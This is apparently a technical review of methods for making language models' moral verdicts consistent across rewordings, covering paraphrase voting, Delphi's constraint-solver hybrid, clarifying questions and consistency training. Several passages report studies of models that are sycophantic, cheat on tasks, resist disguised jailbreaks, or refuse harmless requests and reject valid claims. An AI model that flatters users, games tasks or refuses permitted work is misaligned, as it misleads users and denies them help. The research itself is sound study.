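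A program that starts from the user's words will probably choose poor paraphrases. It may expand "fasting" into "keeping a fast" and "observing a fast", and "not eating" into "going without food" and "skipping meals". The model could give the same verdict on every phrase within each group, and the two groups' verdicts would still conflict. To prevent this, the program would have to put all the phrases in one group, which it should do only if they describe the same case.

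Li, Tan and colleagues measured how much error paraphrases can share. Their robot-control model had learned each task from a single fixed instruction. It succeeded 85.6% of the time with that instruction and 47.6% with a paraphrase. Combining three paraphrases gave 53.2%, an improvement small enough to be chance. Movements can't be counted like votes, so the program chose the movement closest to the others. Combining four random samples from one paraphrase gave 58.0%, still far below the result with the original instruction. This model is an extreme case. Chat models have seen far more varied language, so their paraphrases should share less error.

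More elaborate ways of combining answers bring small gains. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) gives more weight to answers that survive very different paraphrases. This method beat a plain majority vote by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points on five sets of maths and science questions. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) shows the model its own answers to the paraphrases and asks it to pick the best. On a moral question, the same connotations could also influence that choice.

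### Delphi's hybrid version

Voting does not account for how the questions are related. Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version of Delphi that does, partly to correct errors such as the original model's approval of genocide that creates jobs. The hybrid includes the original model without changing it.

The program first has GPT-3 paraphrase the event. It keeps paraphrases that are similar in length to the original, give the participants the same roles, and pass an entailment check in both directions. It also splits the event at words such as "because", "if", "when" and "by". For example, it splits "shooting a bear to save your child" into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi then judges the whole event, the paraphrases and the parts.

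Further verdicts come from ten moral principles based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the morality that thoughtful people use without spelling it out. They include rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. A program can't apply "do not kill" directly to a sentence, so a model called COMET first suggests likely facts about the event, such as what the person wanted and what they needed beforehand. It makes five suggestions for each of 11 kinds of fact. The program counts the morally important words in these suggestions, and simple rules turn the counts into verdicts. For example, if the suggestions point more strongly to protecting life than to killing, the verdict is probably neutral. Jiang and colleagues chose Gert's list as a demonstration and note that other rules could replace it.

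The program next looks for verdicts that clash. It checks three relations:

- identity, where two verdicts concern the same moral concept and should match;
- entailment, where one verdict follows from another about a different concept;
- contradiction, where two verdicts can't both stand.

It then has to decide which verdicts to keep. This is a MAX-SAT (maximum satisfiability) problem, in which a solver looks for the choice that satisfies as many conditions as possible, or the greatest total weight of them, when they can't all hold. Let xᵢ be 1 if the program keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it. The solver maximises

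Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

The first sum rewards keeping verdicts. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases, and 1 for verdicts on the parts and verdicts from Gert's rules. The second sum covers the clashing pairs. Each xᵢⱼ is 0 or 1, and the condition allows xᵢⱼ = 1 only if the program drops at least one verdict of the pair. A majority vote among the remaining verdicts gives the final label.

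With these weights, the formula leaves many contradictions in place. Suppose two paraphrases get opposite verdicts and nothing else is in the graph. Keeping both scores 3 + 3 = 6, while dropping one scores 3 + 1 = 4, so the solver keeps both. Dropping a verdict of weight 3 raises the score only if that verdict clashes with at least four others that stay. The method therefore removes isolated verdicts that conflict with much of the graph, and leaves more evenly balanced conflicts to the vote.

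In the published example, Delphi judged "mass genocide for greater good" neutral, but nearly every other verdict in the graph was negative, including those on two paraphrases and those from Gert's rules. The final verdict was negative. A plain majority vote would have given the same answer, so the example is better evidence for the value of the extra verdicts than for the value of the solver.

The hybrid version was 3.7% more accurate than the original Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the public website and 2.0% less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. The loss is plausible because each paraphrase, part or rule it adds can introduce a mistake into a case that Delphi had judged correctly. If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid is more accurate overall only when at least 35% of queries resemble the difficult ones. The gain may also be overstated, since Jiang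 and colleagues collected queries that Delphi found hard, and a system could do better on those merely by disagreeing with Delphi more often.

Both figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the hybrid version contradicts itself less often. But the graph lets a developer see which verdicts produced an answer and correct a faulty rule.

### Three phrases that must agree

A stricter version of MAX-SAT requires related phrases to get the same verdict and looks for the cheapest way to achieve this. Suppose a model returns these verdicts, with weights that represent its confidence:

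| Phrase | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "fasting" | good | 0.8 |
| "abstaining from food for a day" | good | 0.55 |
| "not eating for a day" | bad | 0.6 |

The cost of a shared verdict is the total weight of the verdicts it overrules:

cost of "good" = 0.6

cost of "bad" = 0.8 + 0.55 = 1.35

"Good" has the lower penalty, so the program returns it for all three phrases. A simple majority vote would give the same result here, but weights can reverse a majority. If the two "good" verdicts had weights of 0.4 and 0.45 and the "bad" verdict had a weight of 0.9, "bad" would win by 0.9 to 0.85.

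This is an improvement only if the confident verdicts are more often right. A loaded word can make a model more confident as well as more favourable. The 0.8 for "fasting" may come from the word's connotation, in which case the calculation gives the most influence to the most biased verdict.

The method fails more seriously when the phrases describe different people. Suppose the user typed "not eating for a day" about her father, who has pneumonia and can't keep food down. The verdict "bad", meaning that something is wrong, was correct for him, and "good" was correct for a healthy person who chose to fast. The weights and costs are the same as before, so the program changes his verdict to "good". This removes a correct difference between the verdicts, and a test for contradictions would not detect the error.

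Better verdicts wouldn't prevent this error, because it comes from the requirement that the phrases agree. Such requirements are often wrong when a program creates them. In the robot experiment, a language model approved all 240 paraphrases, but one of the researchers judged that 78 of them changed the task.

A developer can make the requirement less strict by giving it a weight too. If the penalty for letting the third phrase differ is 0.5, it is lower than the 0.6 penalty for overruling that phrase's verdict, so the verdict on the father stays "bad". But the same setting would also leave a real contradiction in place when all three phrases describe a healthy woman. No weight is right for both cases, so the program has to determine which case applies.

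### Constraint solvers for factual answers

Researchers first used such solvers to reconcile factual answers. BeliefBank (2021) stored a model's answers with hand-written rules about which statements imply others, and a solver flipped answers that conflicted with the rest. ConCoRD, introduced in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), collected several candidate answers to each question and used an inference program to find the links between them, according to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025). *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) applied a solver to a tree of the model's own explanations.

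*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) presents a benchmark of 390 case files about matters such as scheduling and access control, each with five to eight related questions. Majority voting can leave contradictions between answers because it settles each question separately. The paper's program translates each answer into logic as it arrives and checks whether all the answers so far can be true together. If they can't, a solver identifies a conflicting group, and the language model revises as few answers as possible.

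The share of consistent sets rose from 0.56 to 0.94. A large rise is unsurprising, since the program enforces the property that this score measures. It is more impressive that accuracy on individual questions hardly changed, and that the models didn't become consistent by answering "unknown" more often.

Moral questions are harder to treat this way. Logic determines which answers about the case files fit together, because the files state all the relevant facts and rules. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) used AI agents and human annotators to translate moral answers from three small models into logic, and found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons. However, their prompts also varied the moral tension slightly, so some of the differences in the answers may be justified. They didn't repair the contradictions, and a program that did would need someone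 to decide which differences between the prompts matter morally.

### Asking for the missing fact

The daughter of the man with pneumonia could have prevented the mistake with one sentence of detail. ClarifyDelphi (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) prompts users for such details. It shows the user Delphi's first verdict along with a question, adds the user's answer to the description, and runs Delphi again on the expanded description.

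The difficulty is choosing a useful question. Pyatkin and colleagues collected questions from crowdworkers, five for each of 6,425 situations, and trained a model to write similar ones. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. For each question, another model imagines one answer that would strengthen the first verdict and one that would weaken it. Delphi judges the situation with each answer added, and the reward is

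r = JSD(P_w ‖ P_s),

where P_w and P_s are Delphi's probabilities for its three labels after the weakening and the strengthening answer. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.

Suppose someone types "fasting" and the system asks why. If the answer "for Ramadan" makes "good" 90% likely and "to lose weight, though I'm already underweight" makes "bad" 90% likely, the reward is 0.53 (with base-2 logarithms and no probability on "neutral"). If the system asks when the fast began and neither answer affects the verdict, the reward is zero.

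People judged the questions for 500 new situations by trying to think of one answer that would support their own verdict and one that would reverse it. ClarifyDelphi's questions scored 0.44 out of 1 for allowing both, compared with 0.34 without reinforcement learning. Questions that just began with "why" scored 0.37, so a developer could get much of the benefit with almost no work.

Flips in Delphi's verdict were a poor measure of question quality. One alternative system wrote many questions for each situation and picked the one whose imagined answers changed Delphi's judgment most. Its answers flipped Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but people rated its questions only 0.35. Some of those flips were probably reactions to wording. The reward doesn't distinguish an answer that adds an important fact from one that adds a loaded word, and Pyatkin and colleagues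 acknowledge that Delphi's inconsistency limits their method.

The reward also leaves out how likely the worrying answer is and how much harm a mistake would do. A simple rule would be to ask when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the missing fact makes the verdict wrong, L is the harm of the wrong verdict, and c is the trouble of answering. If 5% of people who ask about fasting are in danger, and wrongly approving does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary question, then p × L is 5 and c is 1, so the system should ask. It needn't ask a man who has already mentioned his doctor's instructions for a blood test.

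### Whether current models ask

Chat models can ask their own questions without a separate system like ClarifyDelphi, and they are fairly good at it when told to. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six models and a group of lay people what further information would help them judge a moral situation. On familiar test cases, raters slightly preferred four models' answers to the best human ones, by a margin equivalent to winning about 55% of comparisons. On new cases with the important facts hidden among irrelevant ones, only Gemini 1.5 Flash kept a clear advantage.

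Without that instruction, models usually answer straight away. The best recent evidence is from law, where a missing fact can also reverse a verdict. *LexPilot* (2026) tested three models on lay people's questions about Chinese civil cases, with essential details missing. The models pointed out that details were missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time, and predicted the verdict directly in 34.4% to 41.3% of cases. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested models on deciding whether claimants were eligible. When a file was incomplete, the right response was to defer, but almost all models did so less than 35% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 68% of the incomplete claims, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

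*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness across 20 datasets, including the moral dilemmas of MoralChoice. Two models with extra training in reasoning withheld a definite answer 24% less often than the ordinary versions. Instructions to admit uncertainty helped but didn't solve the problem. These models are now old, but the legal results suggest that newer ones have the same problem.

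AbstentionBench puts MoralChoice under subjective questions, separately from questions that lack context, and a model should handle the two differently. When someone types only "not eating", the model should ask for the missing fact. When a healthy, well-informed pregnant woman asks whether to keep a religious fast, her doctor may be able to settle the medical risk, but people will still disagree about how much risk devotion justifies. The model can't resolve that disagreement by asking more questions, so it can only explain it.

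### Answering "it depends"

A model can also give a conditional answer, such as "Going without food for a day is fine for most healthy adults who choose it, but dangerous for someone who is underweight or takes insulin." This answer works whether the question says "fasting" or "not eating", because it gives the verdict for each main kind of case instead of combining them into one label. The wording of the question no longer has to determine which case counts most.

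Many tests can't give a model credit for reconciling conflicting verdicts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that a test with two options leaves out compromises and requests for clarification. *MoReBench* (2025), which grades the reasoning, rewards answers that reach different conclusions under different assumptions and name the facts that would change those conclusions.

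Models given "undecided" as an option may still use it poorly. In the kidney-allocation dilemmas of *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), most models rarely chose it, and even the model that chose it most did so much less often than people did. *CLASH* (2025) reports the opposite error. Two small models reasoned that a long wait in an emergency room went against a person's core value, which implied the answer "No", but then chose "Ambiguous".

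A model that always answered "it depends" would be consistent but useless, like the model that always says "bad". The conditions a model attaches to its verdicts can also conflict, as when the reply to "fasting" mentions only religious duty and the reply to "not eating" mentions only eating disorders. A tester can check for this by giving the model fully described cases and comparing its verdicts with the conditions it stated.

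### Which remedy suits which use

| Remedy | Extra cost | Most likely error | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one wording | One model call per run | Keeps the bias of that wording | Close calls that vary from run to run |
| Voting over paraphrases | One call per paraphrase, plus writing and checking them | Keeps the bias the paraphrases share | Automatic filters, where there is nobody to ask |
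| Constraint solver | Calls for every related description, plus finding the links | Makes different cases agree | Sets of questions with stated facts and fixed rules |
| Clarifying question | The user's time | Asks about the wrong fact, or gets an inaccurate answer | Personal advice, where a missing fact could reverse the verdict |
| Conditional answer | A longer reply | Becomes vague or omits the condition that matters | General questions and short phrases |

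Li, Tan and colleagues found that processing four phrasings together still took 2.98 times the computing resources of processing one. That may be acceptable for a program that screens story sentences, since it has no user to question. Clarifying questions need fewer model calls but more patience from the user. Pyatkin and colleagues limited ClarifyDelphi to three rounds because its questions became less relevant and more repetitive after that, and found that the first two questions usually brought out the most important context.

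A developer might combine a question with a conditional answer. For example, if a woman with an eating disorder types "fasting" and the model approves, voting across paraphrases would probably confirm the approval, since most paraphrases of "fasting" are respectful. Asking about her health could reveal the danger, but she may not answer honestly. Stating when fasting is dangerous would warn her whether or not she discloses anything.

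## Training models to give consistent verdicts

Voting, constraint solvers and clarifying questions leave the model unchanged, so the extra work has to be repeated for every query. A developer who can retrain the model can try to remove the contradictions through training. The simplest way is to add reworded examples to the training data. The developer can also penalise the model for judging equivalent descriptions differently, or use reinforcement learning to reward good moral arguments and hope that steadier verdicts follow. There is good evidence that such training can make answers more consistent, but much less evidence that it improves moral verdicts.

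### Reworded copies with the same label

The ordinary training loss compares each description only with its own label, but giving two descriptions the same label links their verdicts indirectly. Suppose the training data contain "A healthy woman is fasting from dawn to dusk, as her religion asks", labelled good. The developer adds a copy with "is not eating" in place of "is fasting" and keeps the label. A model that relies on the word "fasting" will misjudge the copy, so training makes it rely more on details that both versions share, such as the woman's health and her religion.

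The copies need to be full descriptions, because giving the bare phrases "fasting" and "not eating" the same label would teach the model to judge a religious fast the same way as a neglected child going without food.

Most recent tests of this method use factual questions. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) made small models about as consistent across paraphrases as much larger ones. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses paraphrases that are especially hard for the model, and its strictest score counts a question as correct only if the model answers every paraphrase correctly. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, replace written paraphrases with small changes to the model's internal representation of a prompt. They search for a change that harms the answer but keeps the meaning, then train the model to answer well despite it. Compared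 with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the model's win rate on the worst wording of each prompt by only 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

Someone also has to label the moral descriptions. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* trains two small Llama models on answers from GPT-4, the most consistent model in its comparison, instead of human labels. This is cheap, but the small models can learn GPT-4's mistakes along with its consistency. An answer key would expose such mistakes on factual questions, but many moral questions don't have one.

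### Delphi+ and its users' questions

Delphi+ is an early example of using new labels to correct a moral-judgment model's known failures. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries that visitors had typed into Delphi's website. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race, and 30,000 other social identities such as religion and nationality. At least three annotators saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The team then trained Delphi+ on these labels and Delphi's original training data.

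The bias test combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Any statement a model disagreed with counted as an error. The error rate fell from 1.3% for Delphi to 0.7% for Delphi+, or from roughly 105 statements to 57.

Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced Delphi's errors to 0.2% without retraining, and Delphi+'s to 0.1%. The wording therefore made more difference than the new labels. The two wordings can differ in meaning, though, because a reader can take "have the right" as a claim about how the world currently treats poor people.

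The test also can't distinguish a fairer model from one that agrees more often, because agreeing is the right answer to all 8,094 statements. A model that agreed with everything would score perfectly. The improvement is probably real, since the new labels covered the same subjects, but it doesn't show that Delphi+ contradicted itself less often.

### A penalty for different answers

A consistency penalty puts two equivalent descriptions into the same term of the loss:

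L = L_task + λ · D(p, p′).

Here p and p′ are the probabilities the model gives each verdict under the two wordings, and D measures the distance between them. The task loss, L_task, is the usual penalty for giving the right verdict a low probability, summed over both wordings. The weight λ sets how much disagreement counts relative to error.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) defines D as the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions. D is zero only when the two distributions match. The table uses invented probabilities to apply this measure to the dangerously underweight woman, for whom the right verdict is "bad".

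| "Bad" for "fasting" | "Bad" for "not eating" | Task loss | Distance | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 1.97 | 0.56 | 2.52 | 4.20 |
| 20% | 20% | 3.22 | 0 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The total is always lowest when the model judges both wordings correctly, but training proceeds in small steps and may not reach that point. When λ is 1, the total is lower if the model contradicts itself than if it is wrong twice, but this reverses once λ exceeds about 2.2. A high weight can therefore push the model to change its one correct verdict to match the wrong one. Without the task loss, the last two rows would be equally good.

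Sadanandan and Behzadan encountered this problem with MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. For one X-ray, the model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?", though the two questions mean the same thing. When the researchers trained it with the penalty alone, it began answering "Yes" to every question, which made it perfectly consistent but no more accurate than guessing.

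Training on 500 pairs of questions with both terms in the loss reduced the flip rate on 158 test questions from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On X-rays from another collection, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

The training mostly made the model's errors more stable. Afterwards, the model got 28 of the 158 questions wrong but changed its verdict under rewording on only seven. If the accuracy figure refers to the original wordings, the model must have repeated at least 21 of those errors when the questions were reworded. Before training, it could have repeated as few as two.

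The penalty extends easily to more than two wordings. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) averages the distance over every pair, so four wordings give six comparisons and no single wording serves as the standard. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) summarises an earlier method that compares one clean wording with one altered version. That method recovered much of the performance that models lost when prompts were altered.

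Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general version that scores whether a group of answers is consistent, using the same kind of rule as a metamorphic test. The rule can require answers to be equal, one answer to follow from another, or one to contradict another. A developer could therefore turn almost any test for contradictory verdicts into a training target.

### The model's own answer as the target

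In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train a model on its own answers instead of labels. They record its answer to a plain question, then train it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as the user saying they like a particular wrong answer. The tendency to go along with users in such cases is called sycophancy.

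After this training, Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion on 79.5% of questions, up from 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%. When the same exam questions came without a suggestion, accuracy changed by only about one point, up for Gemma and down for Gemini.

A second experiment had a larger drawback. Irpan and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests even when the user disguised them, for instance as role-play. On one test set, the share of disguised requests that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a set of 105 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, the share the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this second drop to how they selected the final model, and expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would address it.

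This method is harder to apply to loaded words because it needs one prompt whose answer can be trusted. That prompt can be a question with the user's opinion left out, but neither "fasting" nor "not eating" is obviously neutral. If the model judges the underweight woman correctly only when she is "not eating", using its answer to "fasting" as the target would teach it to misjudge her under both wordings. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only prompts on which the original behaviour was safe. Applying that filter to moral verdicts would require someone to judge first whether the verdicts are correct.

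### Rewarding good arguments

The Google DeepMind study *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026) tested whether training a model to argue well would also make it judge well. A large model extracted 185 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. A logic solver kept 156 in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The researchers paired each dilemma with each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, to make 780 prompts.

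For each prompt, Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, wrote eight arguments. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, which took 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Reinforcement learning then made the kinds of argument that won these comparisons more likely.

The researchers then tested the model on other material. They reversed the order of the options in the disputed scenarios from the MoralChoice survey, and tested the model on 1,391 posts from people seeking advice, each told from both sides of the conflict. They also compared the training with a much simpler method, putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt.

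| Measure | Original model | After training | Four chosen examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flipped with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Siding with the narrator from both sides | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepting the user's framing of events | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Clear scenarios called irresolvable, out of 587 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 103 |

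Training halved the order flips but barely changed how often the model sided with the narrator. It also made the model more willing to accept the user's framing. On a test about the morals of fables, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The share of replies that gave only indirect advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, and the model used words such as "must" and "should" much more often in its arguments. Users would probably have found the trained model more authoritative, although none of these tests showed clearly better judgment.

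The four chosen examples reduced order flips to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, both larger reductions than training produced, though each test used a different set of examples chosen for it. The chosen examples also made the model accept the user's framing far more often and call more of the clear scenarios irresolvable. Even random examples reduced order flips to 4.3%, while making the other three measures worse. A low flip rate is evidently easy to produce and is weak evidence about the rest of a model's judgment.

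The results come from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. Two variants of the training reduced order flips by similar amounts, but left the model siding with the narrator more often than the main version did. The framing scores are less certain because the model graded its own replies. A larger model flagged many more replies than the small model did, but the share it flagged also rose after training, from 54.3% to 58.6%.

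The study's title is slightly misleading, because siding with both parties to the same conflict is a contradiction. The training made verdicts consistent when the order of the options changed, but left them inconsistent when the narrator changed. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preferences became more dependent on order, with flips rising from 29.9% to 38.5%. The fable test is better evidence that a model can become more consistent without becoming more correct, since it has an answer key, but accuracy there dropped by only about three points.

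### Consistency of the wrong kind

Training can also spread a wrong verdict to every wording of a question. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. With the most effective methods, cheating on tasks became less common in 80% of runs, and broad harmful tendencies in about 75%. But sycophancy decreased in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and usually increased.

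Africa and Mani propose that pressure to agree removes faults that come and go but strengthens stable ones. Their experiments only partly support this, because much of the improvement came from retraining models on their own outputs without selecting for consistency. Their models had also been trained to confirm users' answers before the consistency training began, which may explain why the sycophancy result seems to conflict with Irpan and colleagues' success.

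Contrast pairs help to stop a model from giving the same verdict to cases that differ in ways that matter. For example, the training data might include a woman who fasts on her doctor's advice, labelled good, and one who fasts against it, labelled bad. A model that confidently labels both bad will have a high task loss. The consistency penalty must not apply to such pairs, or it will teach the model to ignore the doctor's advice. It could easily be applied to them by accident when a program writes the paraphrases, since automatic checks often miss changes of meaning.

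Contrast pairs preserve only the distinctions that someone thought to include. To stop a model from approving of every religious fast, for example, the training data would need another pair, in which such a fast is safe for one woman and dangerous for another.

A model may also become consistent only under the kinds of rewording it was trained on. To detect this, the developer should keep whole kinds of rewording out of the training data, not just some of the descriptions. For example, training could use synonyms and different sentence forms, while the test uses negation, a change of narrator and translation. Sadanandan and Behzadan's test on a second collection of X-rays is a weaker check, because the images were new but the questions still differed in similar ways. Even so, the flip rate fell by only 43%, compared with 70% on the first collection.

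Evidence from other kinds of prompt is mixed but fairly encouraging. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that lead a model to adopt someone's identity by listing harmless facts about them. With two of the four methods tested, a model trained to resist this for Hitler also stopped adopting the identities of 43 other figures. However, one of those methods made the model's behaviour worse when the figure was benign. Training against disguised harmful requests also reduced sycophancy in one case. The differences between these prompts are larger than swapping "fasting" for "not eating", but the results suggest that gains can extend beyond the training prompts.

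### Whether good judgment requires consistency

One reason to train models for consistency is that contradictions limit accuracy. If a model contradicts itself on a share f of pairs of equivalent questions, its accuracy across both wordings can't exceed 1 − f/2. A model that often contradicts itself therefore can't be a reliable judge, and Pres and colleagues are right that scoring answers one at a time can miss these contradictions.

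Removing contradictions raises a model's maximum possible accuracy but doesn't necessarily raise its actual accuracy. MedGemma's flip rate capped its accuracy at 92.7% before training and 97.8% afterwards. Its measured accuracy was far below both figures and didn't improve on the original test. A model that occasionally contradicts itself can still be more accurate than one that is consistently wrong.

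Whether training helps depends largely on which of two conflicting verdicts the model keeps. If the model is usually right and errs because of a few loaded words, it should usually keep the right verdict. If the wrong verdict is the more stable of the two, it will probably spread. Pres and colleagues accept much of this, since they recommend combining consistency with correct answers or an outside reward to rule out trivial solutions. They also cite Africa and Mani's finding that the training can increase sycophancy.

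The disagreement matters more for moral questions because correct answers are often unavailable. People can label the underweight woman's fast with some confidence, and those labels would keep the model from learning to approve of it. They can't do the same for the healthy pregnant woman who wants to keep a religious fast, so a penalty for inconsistency alone could make the model settle on one answer without any moral reason for choosing it. It would be safer to train the model to state the same conditions and the same disagreement under every wording.

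Developers can also use contradictions to find errors without an answer key. A model that approves of a dangerous fast only when the user calls it "fasting" will fail a paraphrase test, and its developer can investigate. If training makes the model approve of the fast under both wordings, it will pass the test but give worse advice.
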